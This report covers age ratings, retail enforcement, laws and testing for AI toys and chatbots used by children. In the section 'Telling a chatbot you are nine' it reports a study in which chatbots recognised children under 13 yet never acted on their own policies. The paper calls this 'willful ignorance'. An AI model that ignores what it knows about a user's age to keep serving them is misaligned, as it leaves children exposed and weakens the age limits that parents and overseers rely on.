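PIRG's tests show that a toy can fail, but not how often it would fail with a real child. A maker could object, with some justification, that PIRG's researchers steered the toys towards sex and knives, and that few three-year-olds would do the same. Toy laboratories have faced a version of this problem for decades. They apply the roughest treatment they can reasonably expect from a child of the intended age, such as pulling on an eye, even if a typical child would be gentler. For conversation, somebody would have to decide which questions are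 reasonable to expect. A four-year-old may well ask where the matches are. She is much less likely to ask explicit sexual questions, but an older brother might ask them while she listens.

Other testers have found problems without using PIRG's questions. In January 2026 Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). NBC News tested a plush cat sold for "safe roleplay" for children aged three and up and got graphic accounts of historical atrocities (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Other toys NBC tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning or couldn't spell "apple".

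### Shops act first

Shops reacted faster than regulators. After NBC contacted them, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online stores. On 23 November 2026 more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys to children until independent tests show that they are safe. The groups and experts had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. The CPSC's approach to age grading is meant to prevent such contradictions, but it works only if somebody checks the listing.

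By early December Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children. Brands must now get approval before selling them there and meet extra safety and privacy standards, according to Giella. Walmart told Newsweek it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Since Walmart had recently been selling the plush cat, those controls either are new or failed to block it. eBay had not taken steps similar to Amazon's.

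Amazon withdrew Miko as well as GoLabs and Alilo, so it removed the toys with both the best and the worst results in PIRG's tests. That is understandable as an emergency measure, but it gives makers little reason to improve. Approving toys before sale could reward the better makers if Amazon published its requirements and used independent testers. The campaign group Fairplay has asked for an open process that involves experts in child development.

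### A pause with no test at the end of it

California has gone further and banned making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. The governor signed the ban, Senate Bill 867, on 10 September 2026, and it runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16.

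The first draft of California's Senate Bill 867 covered toys for children of 12 or under, according to the California Senate (2025), and a later version covered toys for anyone under 18. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, Reason Foundation objected that the broader version could cover tutoring tools and other educational technology. The final text partly addresses this objection. It does not cover tutoring software, which is not a physical product, but it might still cover an educational robot.

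The ban covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, so a maker might try to comply by removing the toy's memory of past conversations. That would probably make children less likely to become attached to the toy, but it would not stop the toy from telling them where to find knives.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that California's retailers wanted liability only for shops that knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text contains no such condition, so shops have a strong reason to check what they sell. Amazon has said it will not sell the toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

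New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. Fines can reach $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

The Reason Foundation's other objection, that a temporary ban only postpones the question of how to make the toys safe, is harder to answer. Supporters want to use the time to develop standards, but California's law doesn't assign anyone to write them. Congress had an easier job in 2008, because lead paint already had a legal limit and laboratories knew how to measure it. If nobody produces an equivalent test for the toys' conversations by 2031, legislators will have to choose between extending the ban and letting untested toys back on the market.

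A pause still seems reasonable for toddlers, who can't judge a toy's advice and gain little from it that a parent or a picture book couldn't provide. Its effect may be smaller for older children, because the California ban covers only physical toys. A company that can't sell a talking bear to a 10-year-old could still offer the same chatbot as an app.

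## Whether cinemas, shops and app stores keep to the age limits

An age limit on a film or game does little unless somebody turns children away. American law mostly leaves enforcement to the sellers, so it depends on company policy and individual cashiers. Between 2000 and 2012, the FTC tested sellers eight times by sending in children who were too young. The share of children who managed to buy a Mature game fell from 85% in the first survey to 13% in the last. Cinemas, DVD shops and music shops also improved, but by less.

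### Sending children to the till

The FTC's contractor recruited children aged 13 to 16. A parent drove each child to a shop or cinema but stayed out of the transaction. The child tried to buy a Mature game, a ticket to an R-rated film or an album with a warning label for explicit lyrics, and noted whether the cashier asked their age. The contractor required proof of the child's age and a receipt for each purchase. The FTC's *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey* (2000) reports that the first survey covered 1,158 visits. Even the 13-year-olds could buy a Mature game at 76% of the shops they tried.

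The FTC added DVDs of R-rated films in 2003, and later the unrated versions that studios sell alongside them. The table shows the percentage of children who managed to buy each product.

| Product | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| R-rated cinema tickets | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
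| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Unrated DVDs | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 47 | 30 |
| Labelled music | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

Part of the large drop for games between 2006 and 2008 comes from a change in method. Until 2006 the children went to the nearest shop. From 2008 the FTC assigned visits by market share, which for games meant only large chains, and these were by then stricter than other shops. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *New FTC game shopper survey shows major improvement in retail ratings enforcement* (2006), chains with about three-quarters of game sales sold to 35% of the children in 2006, compared with 42% for all shops. So the new method may account for about 7 points of the 22-point drop, and most of the improvement still looks real.

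### Why games improved most

A few chains sold most games, so their head offices could change what happened at thousands of tills. In June 2006, seven retailers with about 80% of game sales promised to train their staff, submit to two undercover audits a year, and let parents return games sold to children against store policy, according to ESRB (2006). But some of these chains were much less careful with films and music. In 2012, Target refused to sell a Mature game to any of the 37 children who tried, yet sold R-rated DVDs to 51%, according to the FTC. Best Buy had a similar gap in 2008, when it sold Mature games to 20% of children and unrated DVDs to 81%, the FTC reported. The same shops, and probably many of the same cashiers, sold both, so the chains must have been treating the products differently.

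One difference was that by 2009, according to the FTC, seven of the eight big game retailers had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for photo identification when they scanned a Mature game. Only three of the eight DVD chains had such prompts for R-rated films. Cashiers asked the child's age in 15% of attempted game purchases in 2000 and 80% in 2009. They also refused 80% of the sales in 2009, so few seem to have asked a child's age and then sold the game anyway.

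Prompts didn't always work, though. Kmart had one for R-rated DVDs but still sold them to 58% of the children in 2009, compared with 35% at Walmart, which also had a prompt, and 65% at Target, which had none. Kmart's prompt for labelled music made no clear difference either. Cashiers can presumably skip a prompt if managers don't object.

Publishing each chain's results may have improved compliance, but the evidence is weak. In 2009 the FTC singled out Toys "R" Us for selling Mature games to 44% of the children who tried to buy them. In the FTC's next survey the figure was 10%. But the 44% was 8 of 18 children, and the chain's figure had been 27% the year before, so part of the apparent improvement was probably luck. The FTC also published Target's poor record on selling DVDs to children, which barely changed between 2008 and 2010–11.

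Pressure from lawmakers best explains why chains took more care over games than over DVDs. Several states had passed laws against selling violent games to children, and the industry was fighting them in court. The retailers announced their 2006 pledge at the Capitol beside three senators, and Game Developer linked it to the recent legislation. Shops that sold violent games to children also strengthened the case for the laws. Shortly before the Supreme Court heard the case over California's law, the Parents Television Council, a campaign group, published its own undercover survey. It said shops had "hardly improved in two years" and urged the Court to uphold the law, according to GamesRadar's *Parents TV Council criticizes 'abysmal' ESRB retail compliance*. The ESRB rejected the group's method and said the results showed improvement.

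The pledge can't have started the improvement, since sales to children had already halved by then. Shops also didn't become laxer after the Court struck down California's law in 2011. In the ESRB's own audit in autumn 2019, its member retailers enforced their policies 86% of the time (Jay, 2019, *UPDATE Fall 2019*). An industry's audit of itself deserves some suspicion, but in 2008 the ESRB's auditors had found the same 80% refusal rate as the FTC. The most likely explanation is that political pressure made the chains set up identity checks for games, and the checks then became routine.

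The warning label on music gives no age, so most shops had no age limit to enforce. Cinemas had less room to improve because they already turned away about half of the children in 2000.

### What the surveys miss

The FTC's shoppers came alone, but most children don't buy their games that way. In the FTC's 2000 survey of families, only 15% of parents said that their child usually bought games without an adult. Among children, the figure was 25%. A parent can buy a Mature game for a 12-year-old without breaking any shop's policy, and no shop can control what a child plays at a friend's house.

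A child can also try more than one shop. If each shop has an independent 13% chance of selling the game, a child who tries five has about a 50% chance of getting it (1 − 0.87⁵). At a cinema with several screens, a child can buy a ticket for a PG film and walk into an R-rated one. The surveys therefore measure how well sellers follow their own policies, not how many children see the films or play the games.

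### Sales without a cashier

Online shops have no cashier to ask for identification. In 2009 the FTC looked at six websites that sold Mature games. All six accepted gift cards, which a child could have bought with cash. Three asked buyers to confirm that they were old enough, which a child could do with one click. Some film websites asked for a visitor's age before playing a trailer, but a visitor who was turned away could press the back button and enter an older age. The ESRB made game companies block this, but a child who lied the first time would still get in.

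The industry also changed how it measures its own performance. The ESRB's auditors test whether a child can buy a Mature game in shops, whereas online they check whether the website shows the correct rating. Retailers scored 96% on the online test in 2019, but that test doesn't measure whether they sell Mature games to children.

Console makers and app stores rely on accounts instead of cashiers to enforce age limits. If a parent sets up a child's account with the right age and turns on the limits, the device can block every game above the chosen rating, which cashiers have not managed to do. If the child uses an adult's account, or the parent never turns on the limits, the device may not block any games.

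App stores have also made their age bands finer. In 2009 Apple rated apps 4+, 9+, 12+ or 17+. In 2025 it replaced 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+, which lets a parent set different limits for a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. A finer scale is only useful, though, if the store knows how old the user is. Google Play uses the age ratings from the IARC questionnaire.

### Laws that put the store in charge

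Texas has passed the App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app or buys anything inside one. Stores must also share the user's age category with each app. Opponents, including a technology trade association and a student group, argue that the law restricts access to news and educational material. Texas argues that without the law, children could reach "any conceivable content" without their parents' knowledge.

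A district court blocked Texas's app age-check law in December 2025. A federal appeals court then let it take effect while the case continues, because it thought Texas would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block enforcement, according to AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito's orders were one sentence each, so they give little indication of how the Court would rule on the law itself.

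California passed a milder law in 2025. A parent setting up a child's device enters the child's age, and the device passes an age range to apps. Nobody has to show a document. Apple and Google already have systems that can tell an app whether a user is old enough without revealing the date of birth, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. A child can get round them by persuading a parent to enter a false age, or by using a cheap second phone.

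An app store's age signal leaves a bigger gap for chatbots, because many also run on ordinary websites that a child can open in a browser without going through the store. Some chatbots don't require an account either.

### Telling a chatbot you are nine

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested what chatbots do in that situation. The researchers used the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity without logging in, in December 2025 and January 2026. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google let them use Gemini through a parent-supervised account.

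The researchers wrote messages for imaginary children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some messages gave the child's age, such as "i am 9 years old". Others only hinted at it, with a homework question or a favourite cartoon. A program typed a message into the chatbot, then asked it to guess the user's age. The program ended by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still answer. In longer conversations, the program sent six hints and then five direct statements, and asked for a new guess after each. The researchers also wrote hints for a teenager and an adult, and ran 1,050 conversations in all.

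The table shows how often the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13.

| Age of imaginary child | After one direct statement | After one hint | After six hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |

The chatbots were good at recognising children who gave their age, but no chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 conversations with imaginary children. Twice, a chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around, without mentioning permission to use the service. The chatbots did change their tone, using childish language such as slang or emojis in between 27% and 33% of replies to the imaginary children, compared with at most 5% of replies to teenagers and adults.

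The paper calls some of this behaviour "willful ignorance". In one conversation, ChatGPT worked out from a birthday that the user was 5, then guessed 16 in its next reply. The chatbots were also more willing to guess an age when the hints pointed to an older user. These results are suspicious, but they don't show that anyone designed the chatbots to overlook children. Language models give contradictory answers on many subjects, and makers may have trained them to be cautious about guessing personal details. The failure to act is much clearer, because the companies' own policies barred these children from using the chatbots.

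Making a chatbot act on a child's age would not be hard. The researchers instructed a version of Gemini to end the chat and send the child to a parent once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 short conversations in which the child gave an age. But this mostly catches honest children. A 9-year-old who gets blocked can open a new window and say nothing about her age, or claim to be 14. Judging by the table, the chatbot would seldom notice if an 11-year-old did this.

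### OpenAI's age prediction

The researchers didn't log in, so their results are little evidence about systems that watch an account over time. One is OpenAI's age prediction, which tries to identify users under 18 and keep unsuitable content from them. OpenAI had not explained whether the system also looks for children under 13, according to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, claiming to be 13 failed to move adult accounts into the teen mode. One message may not be enough to go on, since an adult drafting a story might write as a 13-year-old. But if a direct statement doesn't change the mode, parents can hardly count on subtler clues to do so.

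A system that estimates which users are under 18 will miss some children and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system flags 90% of them and 5% of the adults. It misses 10 children and flags 90 children and 45 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults who have to prove their age. A stricter setting would miss fewer children but flag more adults. A certifier should ask for both error rates, broken down by age, because a system could be good at identifying 10-year-olds but barely able to distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

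### Who should have to prove their age

Parents whose children have come to harm make the strongest case for firm checks. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She told a Senate hearing in 2025 that a "12+" app store rating was not enough and asked for proper age verification, according to Transformer. An age grade on a toy can work as advice alone, because a parent usually buys the toy and sees the box. But a child can start using a free chatbot without a parent seeing its rating, so the rating may have no effect unless someone checks the child's age.

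Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that "there's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive". To keep children out, a company has to check adults too. Its records of faces and passports would attract hackers, and could let a government connect people's names to their questions. A website may keep a copy of a driving licence that a bouncer would just look at and hand back. About 2.6 million Americans have no government identification, and another 34.5 million have only out-of-date identification. They are disproportionately young people and people of colour.

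Some newer methods let people prove they are over a certain age without handing over the document. Alexis Hancock, also of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, prefers these but warns that companies could still combine the answers with other data to build a profile. For example, a user who was under 18 last week and is over 18 today has revealed their birthday to within about a week.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. A parent can put a 10-year-old into a certified children's mode by setting up the account and entering the child's age, without anyone showing a passport. Few parents have much reason to lie about the age if the children's mode is good, and few 10-year-olds have a document that proves their age anyway. The loss of privacy comes mainly from keeping children out of the adult mode, because that means checking everyone's age.

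For general chatbots, an age range that a parent sets on the device seems the best compromise, provided that both chatbot apps and websites have to follow it. It would miss some children, as age checks in shops do. Document checks are easier to justify for sexual roleplay, where a mistake involving a child could be more serious and where the Supreme Court has already accepted age verification for explicit websites. Relying only on the birthday a user enters is the hardest option to defend, since a child may tell the chatbot their real age a minute later.

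Outsiders can test whichever method companies use, much as the FTC tested shops. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested five chatbots in only about 86 hours of automated conversations, with no children involved. A certifier could repeat such tests after every major update, both with adult accounts and without an account, and publish each company's results. Publicity alone did little to improve Target's record on DVD sales, so a company that kept failing should also lose its certificate.

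## Whether parents use ratings and controls

Few children buy their own games, so a rating's effect depends largely on their parents. A parent has to know the rating exists, understand it, check it and act on it. Nearly all American parents know about film and game ratings, and most say they check them. There is much less evidence about whether they understand the ratings or act on them, and the best of it comes from toys.

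### Knowing and checking

The newest film figures come from the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), a survey that the association's rating board commissioned. In November 2025, a research firm questioned 1,502 American parents of children aged 5 to 16 online. It showed them a film's rating and asked how familiar they had been with ratings before seeing it. Of these parents, 85% said they had been "very" or "extremely" familiar with ratings, and 75% said the same about content descriptors. Almost all (96%) said they looked up the rating when considering a film for their child.

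The 96% is probably too high. The survey asked parents where they get the rating and listed several places, along with the option "I do not look for this information". A parent who rarely checks but sometimes notices a rating in a trailer could honestly tick "trailers". The survey also left out families in which the parent or the child had not watched a film in the past six months.

The ESRB pays for a yearly survey of parents whose children play video games. Its president reported in *No News is Good News When It Comes to Appropriate Video Games* (Vance, 2025) that 83% of parents in the latest survey knew of the ratings, and 77% checked them "every time" or "most of the time" when buying or downloading a game. This question is better than the film board's because it measures how often parents check. But if both figures describe the whole sample, about 93% of the parents who know of the ratings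 check them regularly, which would be remarkably high for any household habit.

Most parents surveyed already know of game and film ratings, and awareness has not changed much in years, so more publicity would achieve little. In 2019, 87% of parents who bought boxed games knew of the ESRB's age ratings and 77% regularly checked them (Jay, 2019, *Ratings Awareness and Use Among Parents Remain High*). The MPAA's *Do You Know the System?* (2016) found that 94% of adults with children at home had heard of the film ratings, much the same as in surveys going back to the 1980s.

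Surveys also get higher figures when they name the label they are asking about. *Toy safety awareness and behaviour 2015* (CCPC, 2015), a survey by Ireland's consumer protection agency, asked toy buyers which safety marks they expected to see on a toy. 33% mentioned the CE mark unprompted, and 71% did so after a prompt. The American film survey showed parents a rating before asking about it, so its 85% is more comparable to the Irish survey's prompted figure. Four in ten of the Irish toy buyers said they would buy a toy without the CE mark.

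Children tend to describe less supervision than parents do. In the FTC's 2000 survey, more children than parents said the child usually bought games alone. Sneegas and Plank (1998), in *Gender differences in pre-adolescent reactance to age-categorized television advisory labels*, questioned 203 American fourth and fifth graders, who are mostly 9 to 11. Few said television ratings played any part in their parents' rules, and most had trouble telling the ratings apart. Television ratings were new then, so families may have used them more later. Children may also not notice a parent checking ratings, particularly when the parent quietly rules something out. Still, the gap between children's and parents' answers is a good reason to treat parents' figures as upper limits.

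### What "3 and up" means to a shopper

A parent can read an age label carefully and still misunderstand it. *The Impact of Specific Toy Warning Labels* (Langlois, Wallen and colleagues, 1991) tested this on nearly 200 people in a Baltimore shopping centre who had recently bought a toy for a young child. Each shopper saw three labels on index cards and was asked, for each label, whether they would buy a toy carrying it for a child between 2 and 3.

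| Wording | Would buy the toy |
|---|---|
| Recommended for 3 and up | 44% |
| Not recommended for below 3 | 8% |
| Not recommended for below 3, small parts | 5% |

Many of the shoppers who accepted the first label thought the age referred to a child's mental development. A parent who considers their 2-year-old bright may therefore think a toy labeled "3 and up" is suitable and miss the warning.

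Most of the improvement came from saying who should not have the toy, which cut the share of willing buyers by 36 percentage points. Naming the hazard as well cut it by another 3 points, but few willing buyers were left by then. In another part of the study, shoppers chose between two unlabelled toy fire engines, and about a quarter picked the one with small parts. Of these, 76% later said that they would not have bought it with a "small parts" label. So people who haven't noticed the hazard seem to care about it when a label mentions it.

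The effect in a real shop would surely be smaller. Each shopper saw all three labels, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted. They also had no child beside them asking for the toy.

In 1992 the CPSC declined to propose choking warnings for balloons, marbles, small balls and toys with small parts meant for children over three. *Commission decides not to propose labeling of marbles balloons and balls* reports that the commissioners generally concluded that labels would not have prevented most of the chokings. The agency's own figures gave this conclusion some support. Its staff could work out the right age for 57 products involved in choking deaths since 1980, excluding balls and balloons. Only 17 of these were toys for older children that had killed a child under three, the kind of death a warning might prevent.

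Congress required the labels anyway, and since 1995 they have given the age limit and the reason for it. CPSC's *New Toy Labels Mean Safer Holidays For Kids* argued that parents could now buy a toy for an older child and know to keep it away from a younger one. Fewer children choke to death than in the past, but researchers could not tell whether the rules were responsible, according to Wayne State University's *Data study from Wayne State answers whether federal regulations on toys prevent childhood choking deaths* (2019).

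The warnings could probably have been better. *Legislating Choking Hazard Labels for Toys*, a critique by specialists in how people read warnings, argued that they would have worked better in a standard warning format. PIRG's *Trouble In Toyland 2003* (2003) also found choking warnings on toys that had no small parts, and PIRG worried that this would make the label less useful to parents. Makers have an obvious legal reason to add warnings they don't need, but parents then learn to ignore them.

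### Buying it anyway

Parents who understand an age label may still decide to ignore it. In a survey by The Toy Association, the trade body of American toy makers, 94% of parents who check age labels said they had bought a toy their child was too young for. That figure includes parents who did so only once, so it doesn't show that they usually do. Among those with more than one child, 97% had let the youngest play with an older sibling's toy, and 41% kept all their children's toys together. Asked who was most likely to buy their child an unsuitable toy, parents ranked themselves first, ahead of grandparents and friends.

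In another survey by the trade body The Toy Association, *New National Survey Reveals Concerning Attitudes Toward Toy Safety*, 82% of parents called the age on the packaging "just a suggestion". The toy industry has some interest in drawing attention to parents' mistakes rather than its own. But people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so these answers are probably more reliable than those of the 96% who say they look up film ratings.

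Ignoring the age rating on a film or game can be sensible. A parent who has watched a PG-13 film and thinks it suits their 11-year-old is using the rating as intended. The ESRB's survey found that the most common way parents judged a game was to play it themselves, which 54% did, with the rating a close second. Parents can't judge a choking hazard nearly as well by playing with the toy. Unlike most age labels, a useful one would show whether the age is a matter of taste, which parents can overrule, or of safety, which they should not.

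### An age or a description

Industry surveys show no clear preference among parents between content descriptors and age ratings, although researchers often suggest that parents prefer descriptions of the content. In 2016, 85% of parents found film descriptors useful and 75% found the ratings useful, but in the 2025 film survey 89% called the descriptors helpful and 91% the ratings. Parents of game players valued the two about equally in 2025, when 85% rated content descriptors as very or extremely important and 84% said the same of age categories. None of these questions made parents choose between the two, so they could approve of both.

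The film board's survey also tested which kinds of content matter most to parents. Each parent read descriptions of 16 imaginary films and rated each one on a scale from 1 to 100, on which 28 to 36 meant a strong PG and 37 to 45 a weak PG-13. The researchers estimated how much each kind of content moved the score. A film with no nudity and nothing else objectionable averaged 33, a nude painting raised it to 39, and brief nudity raised it to 52. Parents were more relaxed about bad language, and would accept up to three uses of "bastard" in a PG film. Because these are averages, a family that minds swearing more than nudity would learn little from the rating alone.

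Parents' worries about games have also moved away from content. In the ESRB's survey, parents' biggest challenge was knowing whom their children were communicating with, followed by time spent playing and then unsuitable content. The Marist Poll's *Parents and Video Games, July 2025* (2025), run by a university, found that 20% of adults named online safety and interactions as parents' main concern, while 13% named violent or inappropriate content. Yet parents gave the ESRB's notices about chat and spending the lowest marks of its three labels, at 76%. Perhaps parents learn too little from a notice that "users interact", which confirms their fear that strangers can talk to their child but doesn't describe what protection the game offers.

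### Whether a strict rating attracts children

A strict rating could backfire if children take it as a recommendation. Psychologists call this the forbidden fruit effect and explain it in two ways. People who feel someone is restricting their freedom want it back, and people tend to value hard-to-get things more.

In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 American college students short descriptions of 12 invented films, some with a warning about violence. The warnings made the films more attractive. Warnings, especially those from the US Surgeon General, attracted more people than labels that only described the violence.

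Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues found the same effect in children in 2009. They showed 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 short descriptions of invented games, with a PEGI age label or content label underneath, and asked how much they wanted to play them. The stricter the age label, the more the children wanted the game, even at ages 7 and 8, according to Fox News' *Kids drawn to restricted video games*. HealthDay reported that violence labels also attracted children, especially boys.

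In both experiments, the label was unusually prominent. Bushman and Stack printed theirs in capitals between asterisks, and the Dutch children had little other information to judge by. In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (2012), Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof therefore repeated the test with real covers. They showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of little-known DVDs or games on a laptop. A computer randomly chose which age symbol, if any, each pupil saw, and whether warnings for violence, sex and bad language also appeared. The symbols were in their normal size and place.

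The forbidden fruit effect disappeared. On a scale of 1 to 10, the covers' attractiveness averaged 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. Even the pupils who most liked breaking rules and taking risks showed no effect. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size earlier studies had found. Among the younger group, the content warnings made the covers slightly less attractive, lowering the average from 6.45 to 6.12.

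| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Effect on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushman and Stack, 1996 | 360 US students | Short film descriptions, bold warnings | Raised it |
| Nije Bijvank, 2009 | 310 Dutch, aged 7–17 | Short game descriptions, age or content labels | Raised it |
| Gosselt and colleagues, 2012 | 657 Dutch, aged 9–11 and 13–15 | Real covers, normal symbols | Age: none; warnings: lowered it for ages 9–11 |

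Gosselt and colleagues suggest that the pictures and text on a real cover distract from the symbols. Some pupils may not have noticed the symbols, although the younger group's reaction to the warnings shows that some did. The design may also have hidden part of the effect, because each pupil saw the same age symbol on all six covers that counted. In a shop, games rated 12 sit next to games rated 16, and the contrast may make the 16 tempting. The pupils also judged the covers alone, without friends who had already played the game.

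Restrictive ratings seem to attract boys more than girls. Gosselt and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which the average effect was 0.25 for males and practically zero for females. Sneegas and Plank found that boys were more likely to prefer programmes rated above their age, while girls preferred programmes rated for their own age. An ordinary age symbol probably attracts few children, so this risk is not a good reason to leave ratings off. A large, dramatic warning on an otherwise plain screen is more likely to attract them.

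### How many parents turn on controls

Parental controls can enforce a rating when no parent is in the room. In the ESRB's 2025 survey, 79% of parents said they used controls on a console, computer or phone that their child plays on. *Two-Thirds of Americans Play Video Games Every Week*, a 2026 report from the Entertainment Software Association, the game publishers' trade body, found that two-thirds of parents said they used controls, including 70% of parents of children aged 12 and under. Both surveys come from the industry, which tends to cite high figures when politicians propose new rules, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

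Neither figure measures how many parents block games by age. Console controls can also limit playing time, spending and contact with other players, and a parent who uses only the timer would count as using the controls. The share of children whose console blocks Mature games could therefore be much lower than two-thirds.

Consoles are also easier for parents to control than chatbots. A parent usually buys the console and can set the controls once for every game on it. A chatbot is one of many services that a child can open on a phone, a laptop or a school computer, and each service may have its own controls. ChatGPT's parental controls don't apply when a teenager uses it without logging in. A much smaller share of families is likely to use parental controls on chatbots than on consoles.

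### What an AI label should say

In a 2023 poll by Common Sense Media, 82% of parents wanted a rating system for AI. That shows strong demand, but not that parents would use the ratings. It is also the share of parents who called toy age labels "just a suggestion". Using a rating takes more effort than wanting one, because parents have to look it up and sometimes say no to a child. Common Sense Media also publishes ratings, so it has some stake in the answer. Parents also can't check the rating of a chatbot they don't know their child is using.

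A certificate could even make some children less safe if parents trusted it too much and stopped paying attention. In the ESRB's survey, 73% of parents were confident that the ratings would describe a game's content accurately, although researchers have found many games with no label for their loot boxes. A parent might assume that Acorn's certificate for ages 9 to 12 covers companionship when the certifier tested only homework help, or that it also covers the adult mode on the same website. The toy experiment suggests that parents might also read "9 to 12" as a reading level and give Acorn to a clever 7-year-old.

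The label could prevent some of these mistakes by stating which children should not use Acorn and why. "Not for children under 9: may give unsafe advice and miss signs of distress" would be much clearer than "Ages 9 to 12", provided the tests had found those faults. *Purchase intentions for products as related to preferences for explicitness in warnings* (Vaubel, 1991) reports that buyers in experiments on consumer products strongly preferred explicit warnings that spelled out the consequences. Makers who fear that such a warning would drive customers away may therefore be mistaken, although these buyers, like the toy shoppers, were only stating their intentions.

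The certifier would also have to keep warnings scarce, and should show them only for the uses where a chatbot did worst. Many chatbots already show a notice that they can make mistakes, whether the answer is good or bad, and parents probably give it as little attention as they give a choking warning on a toy with no small parts.

Wording that works on parents may be wrong for children, since prominent warnings attracted young people in some experiments. The simplest solution is to put the warning where parents decide, on the download page or the setup screen for a child's account, and to use plain descriptions in the chat itself. Before settling on a label, a certifier could test this cheaply by showing each parent one version at random, which would avoid the weakness in the Baltimore study. A month later, it could check which children had accounts and which controls were on.

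## How a chatbot could be tested for an age band

To certify Acorn for ages 9 to 12, somebody would have to choose which harms to test for, write questions that children might ask, hold whole conversations with the chatbot, grade its replies, set a pass mark, and test again when the product changed. Each step involves a choice that could turn a pass into a fail. Researchers have built tests that cover parts of the process, mostly to compare AI models. Common Sense Media tested a finished product, ChatGPT for Teens, before and after its launch.

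### Choosing the harms

Some tests of child safety are largely about adult users. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 prompts to test how seven leading models handle the early stages of harm, before anything explicit has happened. In four of its twelve risk categories, the user is a child in a situation such as becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot or using it in place of a therapist. In the other eight, the user is trying to exploit a child, perhaps by posing as an adult the child trusts. The models gave unacceptable replies to between 2% and 58% of the prompts.

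The gap between the best and worst models is huge, but a certifier could learn little about Acorn from the totals, because Acorn is meant for children. The certifier would need separate results for the four categories in which the user is a child. It would also have to mark the replies again, because CAREBench's reviewers considered whether a reply was safe for an adolescent, not for a 9-year-old.

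KIDBench, a test designed for ages 7 to 11, is closer to what Acorn would need. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents the test, which has 50 questions in each of ten categories, including self-harm, bullying, online privacy and harmless curiosity. The questions are based on situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online, and a child psychologist reviewed the questions.

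A certifier must also decide how to combine the results. Common Sense Media pays special attention to five severe harms, which it calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, delusional beliefs and disordered eating. It does not average its scores, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. A chatbot that handled four of these harms correctly 99% of the time but failed a quarter of the tests on the fifth would still average about 94%.

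### Writing a child's questions

KIDBench shows how much the wording of a question can change the result. Arif and colleagues tested 13 models on three versions of each question. The first was a bare question, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, with no sign that a child was asking. The second added a clue, such as a story about a school friend's drawing. For the third, they used the bare question but told the model in its hidden instructions that it was talking to a child aged 7 to 11.

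With no sign of a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5. Clues raised the scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. So telling a model the child's age helped about three times as much as replacing the worst model with the best one. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

The low scores are a little unfair because the grader marked every reply as if it were for a child, even when nothing indicated that the user was one. An adult who asks the same question will usually want an adult's answer. The score with the age stated is the relevant one for Acorn's children's mode, while the score without it applies to a 10-year-old using an adult account. A score of 4.98 also leaves almost no room to distinguish a good chatbot from an excellent one, so a certifier would need harder questions.

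A pass in English should not count for other languages. Arif and colleagues translated the bare questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and the models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in the other three languages. The drop was largest for some of the smaller models, while several stronger ones did at least as well as they had in English.

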